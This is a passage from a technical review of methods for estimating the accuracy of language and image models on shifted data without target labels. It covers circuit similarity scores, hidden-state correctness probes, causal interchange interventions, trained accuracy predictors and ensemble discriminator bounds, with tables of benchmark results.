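| Dataset | Number of target sets | CSS, R² / rho | Best earlier proxy, R² / rho |
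|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9 | 0.912 / 0.983 | 0.645 / 0.617 |
| Satellite images | 10 | 0.723 / 0.750 | 0.428 / 0.717 |
| Tissue slides | 34 | 0.519 / 0.807 | 0.036 / 0.273 |
| ImageNet | 27 | 0.953 / 0.961 | 0.942 / 0.957 |

The nine PACS target sets are random thirds of only three domains, so the rho of 0.983 is weaker evidence than it appears. The result for tissue slides is more impressive, because the earlier proxies had almost no relation to accuracy on those slides.

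*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared CSS and DDB with older measures, again on images. CSS had a rho of 0.98 on PACS but 0.70 on DomainNet, a larger dataset with 345 classes. DDB's rho fell from 0.89 to 0.63. The PACS correlations are almost identical to those of Peng and colleagues, so it is unclear whether they come from an independent test. Ranking models by source accuracy alone gave a rho of 0.73 on PACS, higher than Projection Norm's 0.65.

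Banerjee and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no target data and checks whether a model uses similar circuits for the same class in different source domains, and different circuits for different classes. Its rho was 0.88 on PACS and 0.79 on DomainNet. The measure requires several labelled source domains, and rho fell to between 0.39 and 0.52 when there was only one. Their proof that the measure recovers the true ranking assumes that more accurate models have higher scores, so it doesn't show that they do.

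There appears to be no published test of DDB or CSS on language models. The closest work is *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025), which found in case studies that a language model's consistency in using the same circuit across subtasks predicts some kinds of generalisation, such as to longer inputs. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses circuits in language models to rank individual errors, not to estimate accuracy on a dataset. A language model may be able to do the same computation through different connections, so a changed circuit would not necessarily mean a wrong answer.

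### From a score to an accuracy

A developer can't tell from a Projection Norm of 4.5 whether the classifier is right on 70% or 90% of tweets. The usual solution is to fit a line to the scores and accuracies of labelled datasets. If labelled tweets from three cities have scores of 2, 3 and 5, and the classifier's accuracies on them are 80%, 76% and 68%, the line is accuracy = 88 - 4 × score. A score of 4.5 for tweets from Memphis then gives an estimated accuracy of 70%.

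Labelled Houston tweets alone would give only one point, so fitting the line also requires labelled examples from shifted data. Developers can produce these easily with images, because blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change its label. Peng and colleagues made 39 altered versions of labelled images to set the level of CSS at which to raise an alarm. Text is harder to alter without changing the right label. Adding typing errors usually leaves it unchanged, but replacing Houston slang with Memphis slang may not.

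The line must also hold for the new shift. Yu and colleagues fitted one on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and applied it to adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool the network. The line predicted an error of 28.1%, but the true error was 100%. The other methods predicted errors below zero. In the comparison by Banerjee and colleagues, CSS ranked better than Projection Norm on DomainNet, but its MAE was 9.97 points against 5.96. Labelling about 16 random images would estimate accuracy at least as well as CSS did.

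DDB compares models on one target, so it needs a different line. Fitting that line requires knowing other models' accuracy on the target, which takes target labels, unless a line from another domain happens to fit.

### Computing costs for a large language model

There are no published figures for how much computation these methods take on a large language model, so the table gives a rough comparison. It assumes 1,000 target texts of similar length and training batches of 32. A backward pass, which computes gradients through the whole model, takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much as classifying it.

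| Method | Approximate cost, in forward passes over the target data |
|---|---|
| Average confidence or ATC | 1 |
| Gradient norm of the final layer | Slightly more than 1 |
| Circuit, faster approximation | 3 |
| Circuit, method used for DDB and CSS | 13 |
| Projection Norm, 200 training steps | 20 |
| Projection Norm, 1,000 training steps | 97 |

The circuit figures come from the supplement to *Inside-Out*, which reports that a batch of 32 images took 123 milliseconds for a forward pass and 1,585 milliseconds for finding the circuit. The ratio could be different for a language model. CSS also needs one circuit for the source domain, and Projection Norm needs a reference copy, but the developer can reuse these for every city. DDB needs a new circuit for each candidate model.

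Memory may be the greater obstacle. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 GB to run at 16-bit precision, but fine-tuning all its weights with the Adam optimiser takes about 128 GB, not counting activations. Training a small set of added weights would take much less memory, but the published tests don't show whether the distance between two such sets still correlates with accuracy. Developers can't compute any of these scores for a model available only through a company's interface, whereas ATC needs only the output probabilities.

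## Experiments on hidden states and causal mechanisms

Projection Norm and the circuit measures for image models give one score to a whole dataset. A correctness probe scores each answer separately. It uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes at every layer for every token. Training a probe takes labels from the source domain:

1. Give the model source questions with known answers, and record the hidden state at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the question.
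2. Mark each of the model's answers as right or wrong.
3. Fit a simple classifier that predicts right or wrong from the hidden state.
4. Record the hidden states for the target questions and use the classifier's output as the score for each answer.

The simplest classifier compares the average hidden state for right answers with the average for wrong ones. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 3) for wrong ones. The direction from wrong to right is (2, -2), and the midpoint is (2, 2). A new hidden state's score is its signed distance from the midpoint along this direction, which is 1.41 for a typical right answer and -1.41 for a typical wrong one.

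This procedure doesn't ensure that the probe relies on what causes an answer to be right. The first number in the hidden state might reflect whether the model knows the topic, and the second the length of the question. If the hard questions in the source domain happened to be long, the probe would give length as much weight as knowledge. In a target domain full of long questions, a question the model can answer might have the hidden state (3, 5). Its score would be -1.41, the same as for a typical wrong answer in the source domain.

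Real probes have access to such cues. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe that predicts whether a program will pass its tests before the model starts writing it. Prompt length alone gives 0.657. The study also tried removing the part of each hidden state that could be linearly predicted from prompt length. Developers can use this method only for cues they have thought of.

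### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested how far such a probe transfers. They trained it on the hidden state at the end of each question in TriviaQA, a large set of general knowledge questions. For comparison, they trained a classifier only on a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate model. The table gives the range of AUROC across six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

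| Dataset | Probe on hidden states | Classifier on the question's text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (source) | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| Simple sums | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.60 |

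The text classifier did slightly better than the probe on most models in the source domain but usually worse on new facts, which suggests that the hidden states contain information about what the model knows. On GSM8K, the probe was close to guessing, and adding more TriviaQA questions didn't help. The same probe did well on simple sums, so arithmetic can't be the whole problem.

The hidden states do contain some information about success on GSM8K, so the TriviaQA probes fail there because what they learned does not transfer. Probes trained on GSM8K classified about two thirds of its questions correctly, while the TriviaQA probes classified half correctly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also found that linear probes trained on mathematics and coding problems can predict success on those kinds of problems before the model starts writing.

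Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on their smaller datasets mostly used directions unrelated to one another, and concluded that some probes had learned cues specific to one dataset. Probes trained on TriviaQA transferred best overall, probably because its questions are so varied that no single cue works for all of them. A developer with labels from several source domains should therefore train on a mixture.

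### Answer probes on new datasets

Other probes also use hidden states from the answer. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes on two models and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, tracks how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the most doubtful answers first. A perfect order scores 1 and a random order 0. For Llama-3.1-8B on datasets with short answers, the results were:

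| Data used to train the probe | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the top layer | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | -0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | -0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

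The last column is the probability that the model assigns to its whole answer. This measure needs no training, so it has nothing learned from the source domain that could fail to transfer. On short answers, only one of eleven trained methods beat it in any shifted setting, by 0.59 to 0.57, and that method also uses the answer's probability. On long answers, both the probes and the probability were close to chance outside the source domain.

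New probes trained on the target data worked well, so the hidden states still contained information about correctness after a shift. But the relation between the hidden states and correctness had changed, and relearning it takes target labels. Some design choices reduce the drop in performance, such as averaging the hidden states over all the tokens of the answer. On a different task, averaging scored 0.25, against 0.09 for the last token alone. On the source data the scores were 0.58 and 0.57, so a developer who tested only there would have no reason to prefer averaging.

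*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Moving a probe to another dataset lowered its AUROC by 0.299 when the probe used hidden states and by 0.131 when it used a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. On the new dataset, the attention probe was no better than a plain average of the same measurements, which requires no training.

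### Internal variance

One response is to give the probe fewer features to overfit. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, summarised each token of the answer in three numbers, on the theory that a model's hidden states vary differently from layer to layer when it is making a mistake:

- Generalised variance is the logarithm of the volume over which the hidden states spread across layers.
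- Circular variance measures how much they differ in direction. It is 1 minus the length of their average after rescaling each one to length 1. Two layers that point the same way give 0, two at right angles give 0.29, and two in opposite directions give 1.
- Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token.

A small Transformer then learns from labelled source answers which sequences of these numbers accompany mistakes. The researchers trained detectors for the model Ministral-8B on one question-answering dataset at a time and tested each on the others. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, averaged over seven datasets.

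| Features | Same dataset | New dataset | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 71.2 | 49.4 | 21.7 |
| Internal variance | 72.7 | 60.6 | 12.2 |
| Both | 73.3 | 58.7 | 14.7 |

On new data, detectors trained on hidden states did no better than guessing, while those trained on internal variance kept about half of their advantage over guessing. Adding hidden states to internal variance helped slightly on familiar data but hurt on new data. Output entropy, which requires no training, averaged 64.4 on the same seven datasets, higher than any of the transferred detectors. Stacey and colleagues also found that a simple score that ignores source labels worked better on new data than training on those labels.

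### An interchange intervention on a price

A probe might transfer better if it used only the features that the model relies on to reach its answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, PriceTag, the model must determine whether an item's price is between two bounds. Earlier research had found that a language model does this by checking internally whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answering yes if both are true.

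An interchange intervention tests where the model stores such a check. Take two prompts that the model answers correctly. The recipient asks whether a $5 item costs between $3 and $8, so both checks are true and the answer is yes. The donor asks whether a $9 item costs between $2 and $6, so the upper check is false and the answer is no. The researchers run the model on the recipient and replace one part of its hidden state with the same part from the donor:

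new state = recipient's state + the chosen part of (donor's state - recipient's state)

If the states are (4, 7) and (-3, 1) and the chosen part is the first number, the new state is (-3, 7). If that part holds the upper check, the model should answer no, even though the prices in its prompt haven't changed.

In a real model, a check rarely corresponds to a single number in the hidden state, so the researchers used a search method that learns which combination of numbers to exchange. They trained it on 10,000 pairs of correctly answered prompts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges that produce the predicted answer.

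### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Once the researchers have located the checks, they can use a target prompt as the donor. Suppose the prompt has lira signs instead of dollar signs and the model answers yes. If it reached this answer in the usual way, both checks are true. Copying the upper check from the lira prompt into a dollar prompt where the item is too expensive should then change the answer from no to yes, and so should copying the lower check into one where the item is too cheap. Huang and colleagues repeat this with many verified dollar prompts, a method they call counterfactual simulation. If the answer changes as expected in 90% of them, the model probably used its usual method on the lira prompt and its answer there is likely to be right, whereas a rate of 10% makes that answer doubtful.

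Value probing takes less compute. It trains a classifier on the located part of the hidden state to tell whether a check is true or false, and its score is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely value. A score of 97% means the check has a clear result, while 55% means it is close to undecided.

Both methods need correct source answers to verify the mechanism, but neither needs examples of wrong answers. Both can miss some mistakes. For example, if the model misread 7.50 as 75, its upper check could be clearly false and work perfectly in every exchange, so the wrong answer would get a high score.

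### Results on five tasks

Each task had two shifted versions, which usually lowered the model's accuracy:

| Task | Shifts and change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| PriceTag | Lira signs, 96 to 91%; typing errors, 96 to 80% |
| IOI: find the name that is not repeated | Chinese names, 98 to 83%; rephrased question, 98 to 71% |
| RAVEL: name a city's country | Another language, 90 to 86%; different examples in the prompt, 90 to 78% |
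| MMLU: multiple-choice exams | New option labels, 65 to 60%; a distracting option, 65 to 55% |
| UnlearnHP: pretend not to know Harry Potter | Longer passages, 97 to 96%; rephrased question, 97 to 92% |

The next table gives the AUROC on the source version, then its average over the two shifted versions. Confidence is the average log-probability of the first tokens of the answer, and the ordinary probe uses the last token of the prompt.

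| Task | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | 0.79, 0.70 | 0.96, 0.73 | 0.91, 0.87 | 0.89, 0.82 |
| IOI | 0.94, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.91 | 0.80, 0.71 |
| RAVEL | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.90, 0.83 | 0.91, 0.94 | 0.60, 0.67 |
| MMLU | 0.81, 0.74 | 0.80, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.78 |
| UnlearnHP | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.94, 0.74 | 0.92, 0.82 | 0.77, 0.75 |
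| Average | 0.80, 0.72 | 0.88, 0.71 | 0.90, 0.86 | 0.77, 0.75 |

The ordinary probe nearly matched counterfactual simulation on the source versions but did no better than confidence on the shifted ones. An ordinary probe restricted to the located features averaged 0.78 after the shift, so the choice of features accounts for part of the gain and the exchanges account for the rest.

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation improved AUROC by 13.84% on average. This matches its lead of about 14 points over confidence, the earlier method with the best average under distribution shift (0.86 versus 0.72). The lead would fall to about 6 points if the best earlier method were chosen separately for each of the ten tests, but a developer couldn't make that choice without target labels.

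In a further experiment on RAVEL, the prompt contained two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. With examples from Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and the AUROC of confidence was only 0.69. Counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.93 with both sets of examples.

The main limitation is that someone must already know how the model solves the task. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues knew only how models pick an option from a list, not how they work out answers in law or algebra. Counterfactual simulation did slightly worse there than confidence on the source questions. No comparable account exists for a judgement such as whether a tweet is offensive. The method also requires running the model once for every verified prompt it uses, and the researchers left out a 70-billion-parameter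 model because it required too much compute.

The shifts also favoured the method. Huang and colleagues deliberately changed only features that should not affect the answer, such as the currency sign, so the usual mechanism was still the right one. If a word is an insult in Houston but a friendly term in New York, a classifier could perfectly apply the mechanism it learned in Houston to text from New York and still be wrong.

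### Code in another programming language

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested the same methods on a harder task. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether each one was correct. The methods had to predict whether this judgment was right. The labels came from running the programs' tests in one language (Python, C++ or Java), and the target domain was one of the other two. The table gives AUROC.

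| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, no method was clearly ahead. Changing the benchmark hurt performance more than changing the language. When trained on programming puzzles and tested on practical tasks that use software libraries, all three trained methods for Qwen3-Coder scored between 0.45 and 0.49, below confidence at 0.55.

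Where the approach worked, it worked because of the located features. In a new language, value probing scored 0.70 to 0.75 on the located part of the hidden state, but only 0.48 to 0.61 on random parts of the same size. The exchanges gave no measurable improvement, so value probing, which takes less computation, was enough.

High interchange intervention accuracy did not predict where the approach would work. In some layers of gpt-oss, exchanging the located part of the hidden state transferred the verdict 91 to 95% of the time, yet value probing there had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 after the shift. In two earlier layers, exchanges worked only 54 to 64% of the time, but the AUROC was 0.56 to 0.68. In Qwen3-Coder, layers with an interchange accuracy of 95% did predict well. A successful exchange shows that this part of the hidden state controls the verdict, but not whether the verdict is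 right, and wrong verdicts may be as firm as right ones. Campos and colleagues therefore chose layers by how well they predicted correctness on labelled source data.

The advantage also disappeared when the methods had to predict whether the program itself was correct. They then mostly detected how difficult the problem was. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem had an AUROC of 0.89 in the same language, as high as a probe also given the program. The probe given both was close to guessing, at 0.51, when comparing two programs for the same problem. This is a serious weakness for choosing the better program, but it perhaps matters less for estimating average accuracy, which depends on how many problems are hard.

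### Why a good AUROC does not give an accuracy

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score falls by the same amount. For Ministral 8B on the questions about cities, the TriviaQA probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.84. But with the threshold set on TriviaQA, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) was only 50%, the same as if it had given every question the same label. Nearly all the scores must have been on one side of the threshold, so using the share above it to estimate the model's accuracy would have given a figure near 0 or 100%. The six models' true accuracies on this dataset ranged from 46 to 80%.

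Averaging a probe's scores can give the wrong accuracy for a new domain even if its scores for right and wrong answers don't drift. Suppose a probe gives right answers an average probability of 0.8 and wrong answers an average of 0.3 in both domains. If the model's source accuracy is 60%, the average over all source answers is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%, which is correct. If its target accuracy is 20%, the average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%, which is 20 points too high, although the AUROC can be unchanged. The same score means a lower chance of being right where right answers are rarer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this point about language models that grade answers.

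A developer could correct the estimate by working backwards:

accuracy = (average score - 0.3) / (0.8 - 0.3)

An average of 0.4 then gives the true 20%. But the correction assumes that right answers have the same average score in both domains, and that wrong answers do too. This is a form of label shift, and the scores on the city questions suggest that the assumption can be badly wrong. The correction is also sensitive to small changes in the scores when the probe is weak. If right answers average 0.52 and wrong ones 0.48, a drift of 0.01 in the scores moves the estimate by 25 percentage points.

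Huang and colleagues built their training and test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, although the model's real accuracy on the tasks was between 55 and 98%. This balancing makes AUROC easier to compare across tasks, but the test sets no longer reflect the accuracy that a developer wants to estimate. Huang and colleagues do report the true accuracy on each version of each task. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues and Campos and colleagues also report their models' accuracy on each dataset, but none of the three groups estimates accuracy from its scores. Stacey and colleagues and Srey and colleagues evaluate their detectors only by how well they rank or separate answers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro test the accuracy estimates from their entropy probe.

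## Accuracy predictors trained on other labelled tasks

A correctness probe scores one answer at a time. Researchers can also train a predictor that goes straight from a model's signals on a whole dataset to its accuracy there:

1. Run the model on many labelled tasks. For each, record its signals, such as its confidence on every question, and its true accuracy.
2. Train a predictor, usually a small network or a set of decision trees, to turn the signals into the accuracy.
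3. Run the model on the new, unlabelled task and give its signals to the predictor.

The method needs labels for many tasks, though none for the new one, because each labelled task gives the predictor only one accuracy to learn from. A thousand labelled law questions, for example, provide a single accuracy.

A large language model that answers from a prompt has no clear source domain, unlike the Houston classifier, which its developer fine-tuned on Houston tweets. The language model learned from a vast and usually undisclosed collection of text, so outsiders can't measure how far new questions are from its training data. Research on prompted models therefore deals with "unseen tasks" instead of shifted domains. An unseen task is new to the accuracy predictor, but the language model may have read similar or even identical questions. Here, the labelled tasks are the source domains and the new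 task is the target domain.

### The first large test

Fu and colleagues collected 42,360 observations from 91 datasets in three collections: 57 MMLU subjects, 21 other multiple-choice datasets and 13 sets of open questions that the models had to answer from memory. They tested two LLaMA and two OPT models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which gives 12 combinations of model and collection. Each prompt contained three to five solved examples. They varied these examples, and for MMLU also the wording of the prompt, to get 60 or 150 observations per model on each dataset.

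Different prompts for the same dataset aren't independent tests, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if every observation were independent. For open questions, a predictor could learn from at most 12 other datasets. The solved examples also use labels from the target task, though only three to five.

The predictor's main input is a confidence profile. To make one, the researchers sort the model's confidences on the unlabelled questions from lowest to highest, then keep a fixed number of values from evenly spaced positions in the list (20 for MMLU and 100 for the others). A profile with five values might be 30, 45, 70, 90 and 99%. A profile contains more information than the average confidence. A model that is 70% confident in every answer has the same average as one that is 99% confident in half its answers and 41% confident in the rest, but the predictor can learn that these two profiles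 go with different accuracies.

The simplest baseline predicts the average accuracy on the training tasks. The others are average confidence, with and without temperature scaling, and ATC with thresholds from the training tasks. The table gives the MAE, in percentage points, of a boosted decision tree predictor and then of the best baseline.

| Model | MMLU | Other multiple choice | Open questions |
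|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.4 / 5.3 | 5.2 / 6.3 | 7.0 / 11.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.0 / 5.1 | 11.5 / 8.6 | 9.0 / 13.1 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.8 / 3.5 | 2.6 / 4.6 | 8.1 / 8.4 |
| OPT-13B | 4.5 / 4.3 | 2.5 / 2.7 | 6.0 / 18.0 |

The trained predictor beat the baselines in 8 of the 12 settings. Its clearest advantage was on open questions, where average confidence wasn't available as a baseline. On MMLU, the OPT models were right about 27% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Their accuracy hardly varied between subjects, so predicting the average accuracy worked well. ATC's estimates were off by 20 to 38 points, which suggests that a confidence threshold from one task rarely works for another.

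On average, the trained predictors were as accurate as labelling 40 examples per task, and converting their MAE to a number of labels gives the same figure. On the 21 multiple-choice datasets, however, the predictor was as accurate as labelling about 128 examples for OPT-13B but only about 8 for LLaMA-13B. Fu and colleagues concluded that no existing method was accurate and reliable in every setting.

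Adding the model's embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) to the profiles raised the predictors' average MAE from 6.3 to 7.4 points. The prompts that the predictors chose gave only about 16% of the improvement that the best prompt would have given over an average one.

Wang, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data*, partly addressed the problem of unknown training data by adding the perplexity of the input text as a signal. Perplexity is low when the model predicts the text well, which suggests that it has learned from similar text. They combined perplexity with the probability of the model's answer and trained a single predictor for five language models on 13 open-ended tasks. The best type of predictor had an MAE of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for guessing the training average and 5.1 for labelling 32 examples.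 The worst type had an MAE of 7.3, which is worse than guessing the average.

### Upper and lower bounds from five discriminators

These predictors give a single number without indicating how wrong it might be. In *Predicting generalization performance with correctness discriminators*, Yao and Koller (2023) instead estimate upper and lower bounds on accuracy. They studied parsers, here meaning models that turn a sentence into a structured output, such as a database query, a grammar tree or a list of word classes.

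A discriminator is a second language model, fine-tuned to judge whether the parser's output for a given sentence is correct. Its sentences and correct outputs come from the parser's own training set, so it has to transfer to a new domain but not to a new task. A fully trained parser makes almost no mistakes on its training data, so the researchers collected incorrect outputs from earlier stages of the parser's training.

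Five discriminators were trained from different random starting points. The lower bound is the share of outputs that all five accept, and the upper bound is the share that at least one accepts. The table shows some of the results, in percent, for discriminators built on the language model T5.

| Task and shift | Lower and upper bound | True accuracy | ATC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, new combinations of familiar parts (MCD1) | 56 to 70 | 58 | 73 |
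| The same task, another split (MCD2) | 22 to 36 | 23 | 57 |
| Logical forms, new combinations (COGS) | 90 to 92 | 91 | 100 |
| Assistant commands, a domain with little training data | 66 to 82 | 73 | 66 |
| Word classes, from newspapers to the Brown corpus | 38 to 86 | 61 | 68 |
| Grammar trees, from newspapers to the Brown corpus | 18 to 58 | 34 | 35 |

The true accuracy was between the bounds on nine of ten datasets with T5 and eight of ten with RoBERTa. In all three misses, it was about half a point below the lower bound. Three of the ten datasets were ordinary test sets without a deliberate shift or new combinations.

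This success means less when the bounds are wide, and their widths ranged from 2 to 48 points with T5 and reached 63 with RoBERTa. The 14-point range for MCD1 is informative, since getting a 95% confidence interval that narrow would take labels for about 190 randomly chosen examples. The 48-point range for word classes is less informative, since about 16 labels would be enough to match it.

The bounds measure how much the discriminators disagree and are not confidence intervals. Five discriminators trained on the same examples can all accept the same wrong output. The narrowest T5 range, 1.7 points on a set of word-class questions, was the one that did not contain the true accuracy.

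The midpoint of the T5 bounds was off by an average of 3.2 points across the ten datasets, compared with 9.5 for ATC. However, the method works only for tasks where an output is either right or wrong, and it needs the parser's lists of alternative outputs, which a closed model may not provide. Training the parser and the discriminators also takes about ten times as long as training the parser alone.

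### Adapting a predictor to a new model

The developer of a new model may not want to train a new predictor for it. The evaluator that Pham and colleagues published in May 2026 has one network shared by all models, plus a short list of numbers for each model:

estimated accuracy = g(shift descriptor, context vector)

The shift descriptor measures how far the target data is from the model's training data, based on the model's internal representations of both. It consists of three distances:

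- The Fréchet distance compares the averages and the spread of the two sets of representations.
- The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to examples that are unusual for the training data, such as rare kinds of database query.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets onto many lines and measures how far the points on each line would have to move to turn one set into the other.

The same shift can affect two models differently. For example, two models with 80% accuracy might fall to 70% and 50%. The context vector, a list of 512 numbers, lets the evaluator learn such differences. During training, the researchers alternate between adjusting each reference model's context vector and adjusting the shared network, both times to reduce the error on labelled datasets. For a new model, they keep the network fixed and adjust only a new context vector, which takes about three steps.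 This still requires the new model's true accuracy on labelled datasets, but not on the target.

The labels come from synthetic data. The only language task was translating questions into database queries, for which the researchers generated 3.4 million question-query pairs at a projected cost of about $490. The other tests used images.

Across five language models, the MAE was 3.7 points, compared with 9.6 for the best earlier method and 17.7 for ATC. Averaging the new model's accuracy on the most similar labelled datasets gave an MAE of about 10, so the learned relation between shift and accuracy accounts for much of the improvement. *An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models* (2026) presents an earlier evaluator from the same group. Its average error was 5.3 points on a difficult transfer from WikiSQL, whose questions each concern a single table, to Spider 2.0, which has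 realistic business databases. The best competing method was off by 14.6 points.

For models available only through their text outputs, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, Pham and colleagues computed the distances from a separate model's representations of those outputs. The MAE was 4.7 points. But the descriptor is defined relative to a model's original training data, which outsiders don't have for these models. They must substitute another dataset, and the estimate depends on how well they choose it.

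The error also depends on the reference models. It was 3.1 points when at least three quarters of the tested architectures were also in the reference pool, and 7.5 points when fewer than a quarter were. At a true accuracy of 60%, you would get similar errors by estimating accuracy from about 164 and 28 labelled examples, respectively.

### Ten labelled examples as a rival

A developer who can label a few target examples may not need a predictor. Singhal and colleagues tested this on two distribution shifts that other researchers had designed to expose shortcuts.

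The first shift is from MNLI to HANS. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS to catch models that assume one sentence implies another because they share words, even in a different order. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. A model trained on MNLI can easily learn this shortcut because it gives the right answer for 2,158 training examples and the wrong one for only 261. In the paper's tests, BERT got every pair wrong when the sentences differed only by swapping subject and object.

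The second shift is from QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, to PAWS. The task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains difficult pairs made by swapping words, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" BERT classified more than 90% of QQP pairs correctly but only 33% of PAWS pairs.

Singhal and colleagues created models with different target accuracies by adding small amounts of target data to some models' training data. They then ranked the models using ten target examples. The table shows the percentage of model pairs ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

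| Ranking method | PAWS | HANS, shared word sequence | HANS, shared clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ten labelled examples | 89 | 91 | 82 |
| Average confidence | 9 | 40 | 53 |
| Best measure of word influence | 91 | 91 | 87 |

On PAWS, the less accurate model was nearly always the more confident. Reversing the ranking would have worked there but given only 60% and 47% on the two parts of HANS.

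The measures in the last row estimate how much particular words, such as the swapped words in PAWS, affected the model's answer. They did slightly better than ten labels, but the researchers knew about the shortcut when they designed them. Someone who doesn't know what has changed in the new domain can't design measures this way.

When two models with different architectures were compared on PAWS using ten labels, the better model was identified 77% of the time if the true accuracies were 70% and 81%, but only 55% of the time if they were 81% and 83%. Ten labels are also too few to estimate accuracy well. At a true accuracy of 60%, the mean absolute error would be about 12 points.

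A predictor can also be trained on labels from the target task, which avoids the question of whether other tasks are similar enough. In *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) predicted quality scores for summaries, translations, code and other long outputs from signals such as the consistency of repeated answers. They report useful predictions with as few as 16 scored examples from the same task.

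### What the training tasks must share with the new one

The most obvious requirement is that the labelled tasks have the same answer format as the new domain. Fu and colleagues trained and tested each predictor within one collection, so a predictor for multiple-choice questions had learned from other multiple-choice questions. Their results don't show whether such a predictor would work on open questions, where the model writes an answer instead of choosing among a few options and the predictor has to rely on the probability of the whole answer.

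The range of accuracies on the training tasks also needs to include the model's accuracy on the new task. Nearest-neighbour predictors and random forests average the accuracies they were trained on. If those range from 30% to 70%, the estimate can't fall below 30%, even for a task on which the model fails completely.

The hardest requirement to check is that mistakes produce the same signals in the new domain as in the training tasks. If wrong answers usually come with low confidence in the training tasks, the predictor will learn to treat high confidence as a sign of accuracy. It would then overestimate the Houston classifier's accuracy in New York, where the classifier misinterprets a friendly word with high confidence. It could also overestimate the accuracy of a model that relies on the shortcut HANS tests for.

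A predictor trained on one broad collection of reasoning questions may transfer poorly even to another such collection. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained predictors on MMLU-Pro questions to forecast whether a language model would answer each one correctly. The forecasts were worse on another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, with the largest decline in calibration. The mixture of training tasks also affects how well Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's entropy-based predictor works.

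A developer can partly test how well an accuracy predictor works on new domains, without target labels, by leaving out one whole type of labelled task at a time, such as all the mathematics datasets, and measuring the predictor's error on it. Leaving out random datasets is an easier test because similar datasets remain in the training set.

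## Output entropy on new benchmarks and real conversations

An accuracy predictor needs many labelled tasks, but a probe that scores single answers can learn from one or two labelled benchmarks. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro built such a probe, Entropy Sentinel, which uses the output probabilities that a language model already computes as it writes. They want to use it for monitoring. Companies that run chatbots often have a second model grade a sample of the conversations, and each graded conversation adds to the cost.

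### From token probabilities to an accuracy

The method has five steps:

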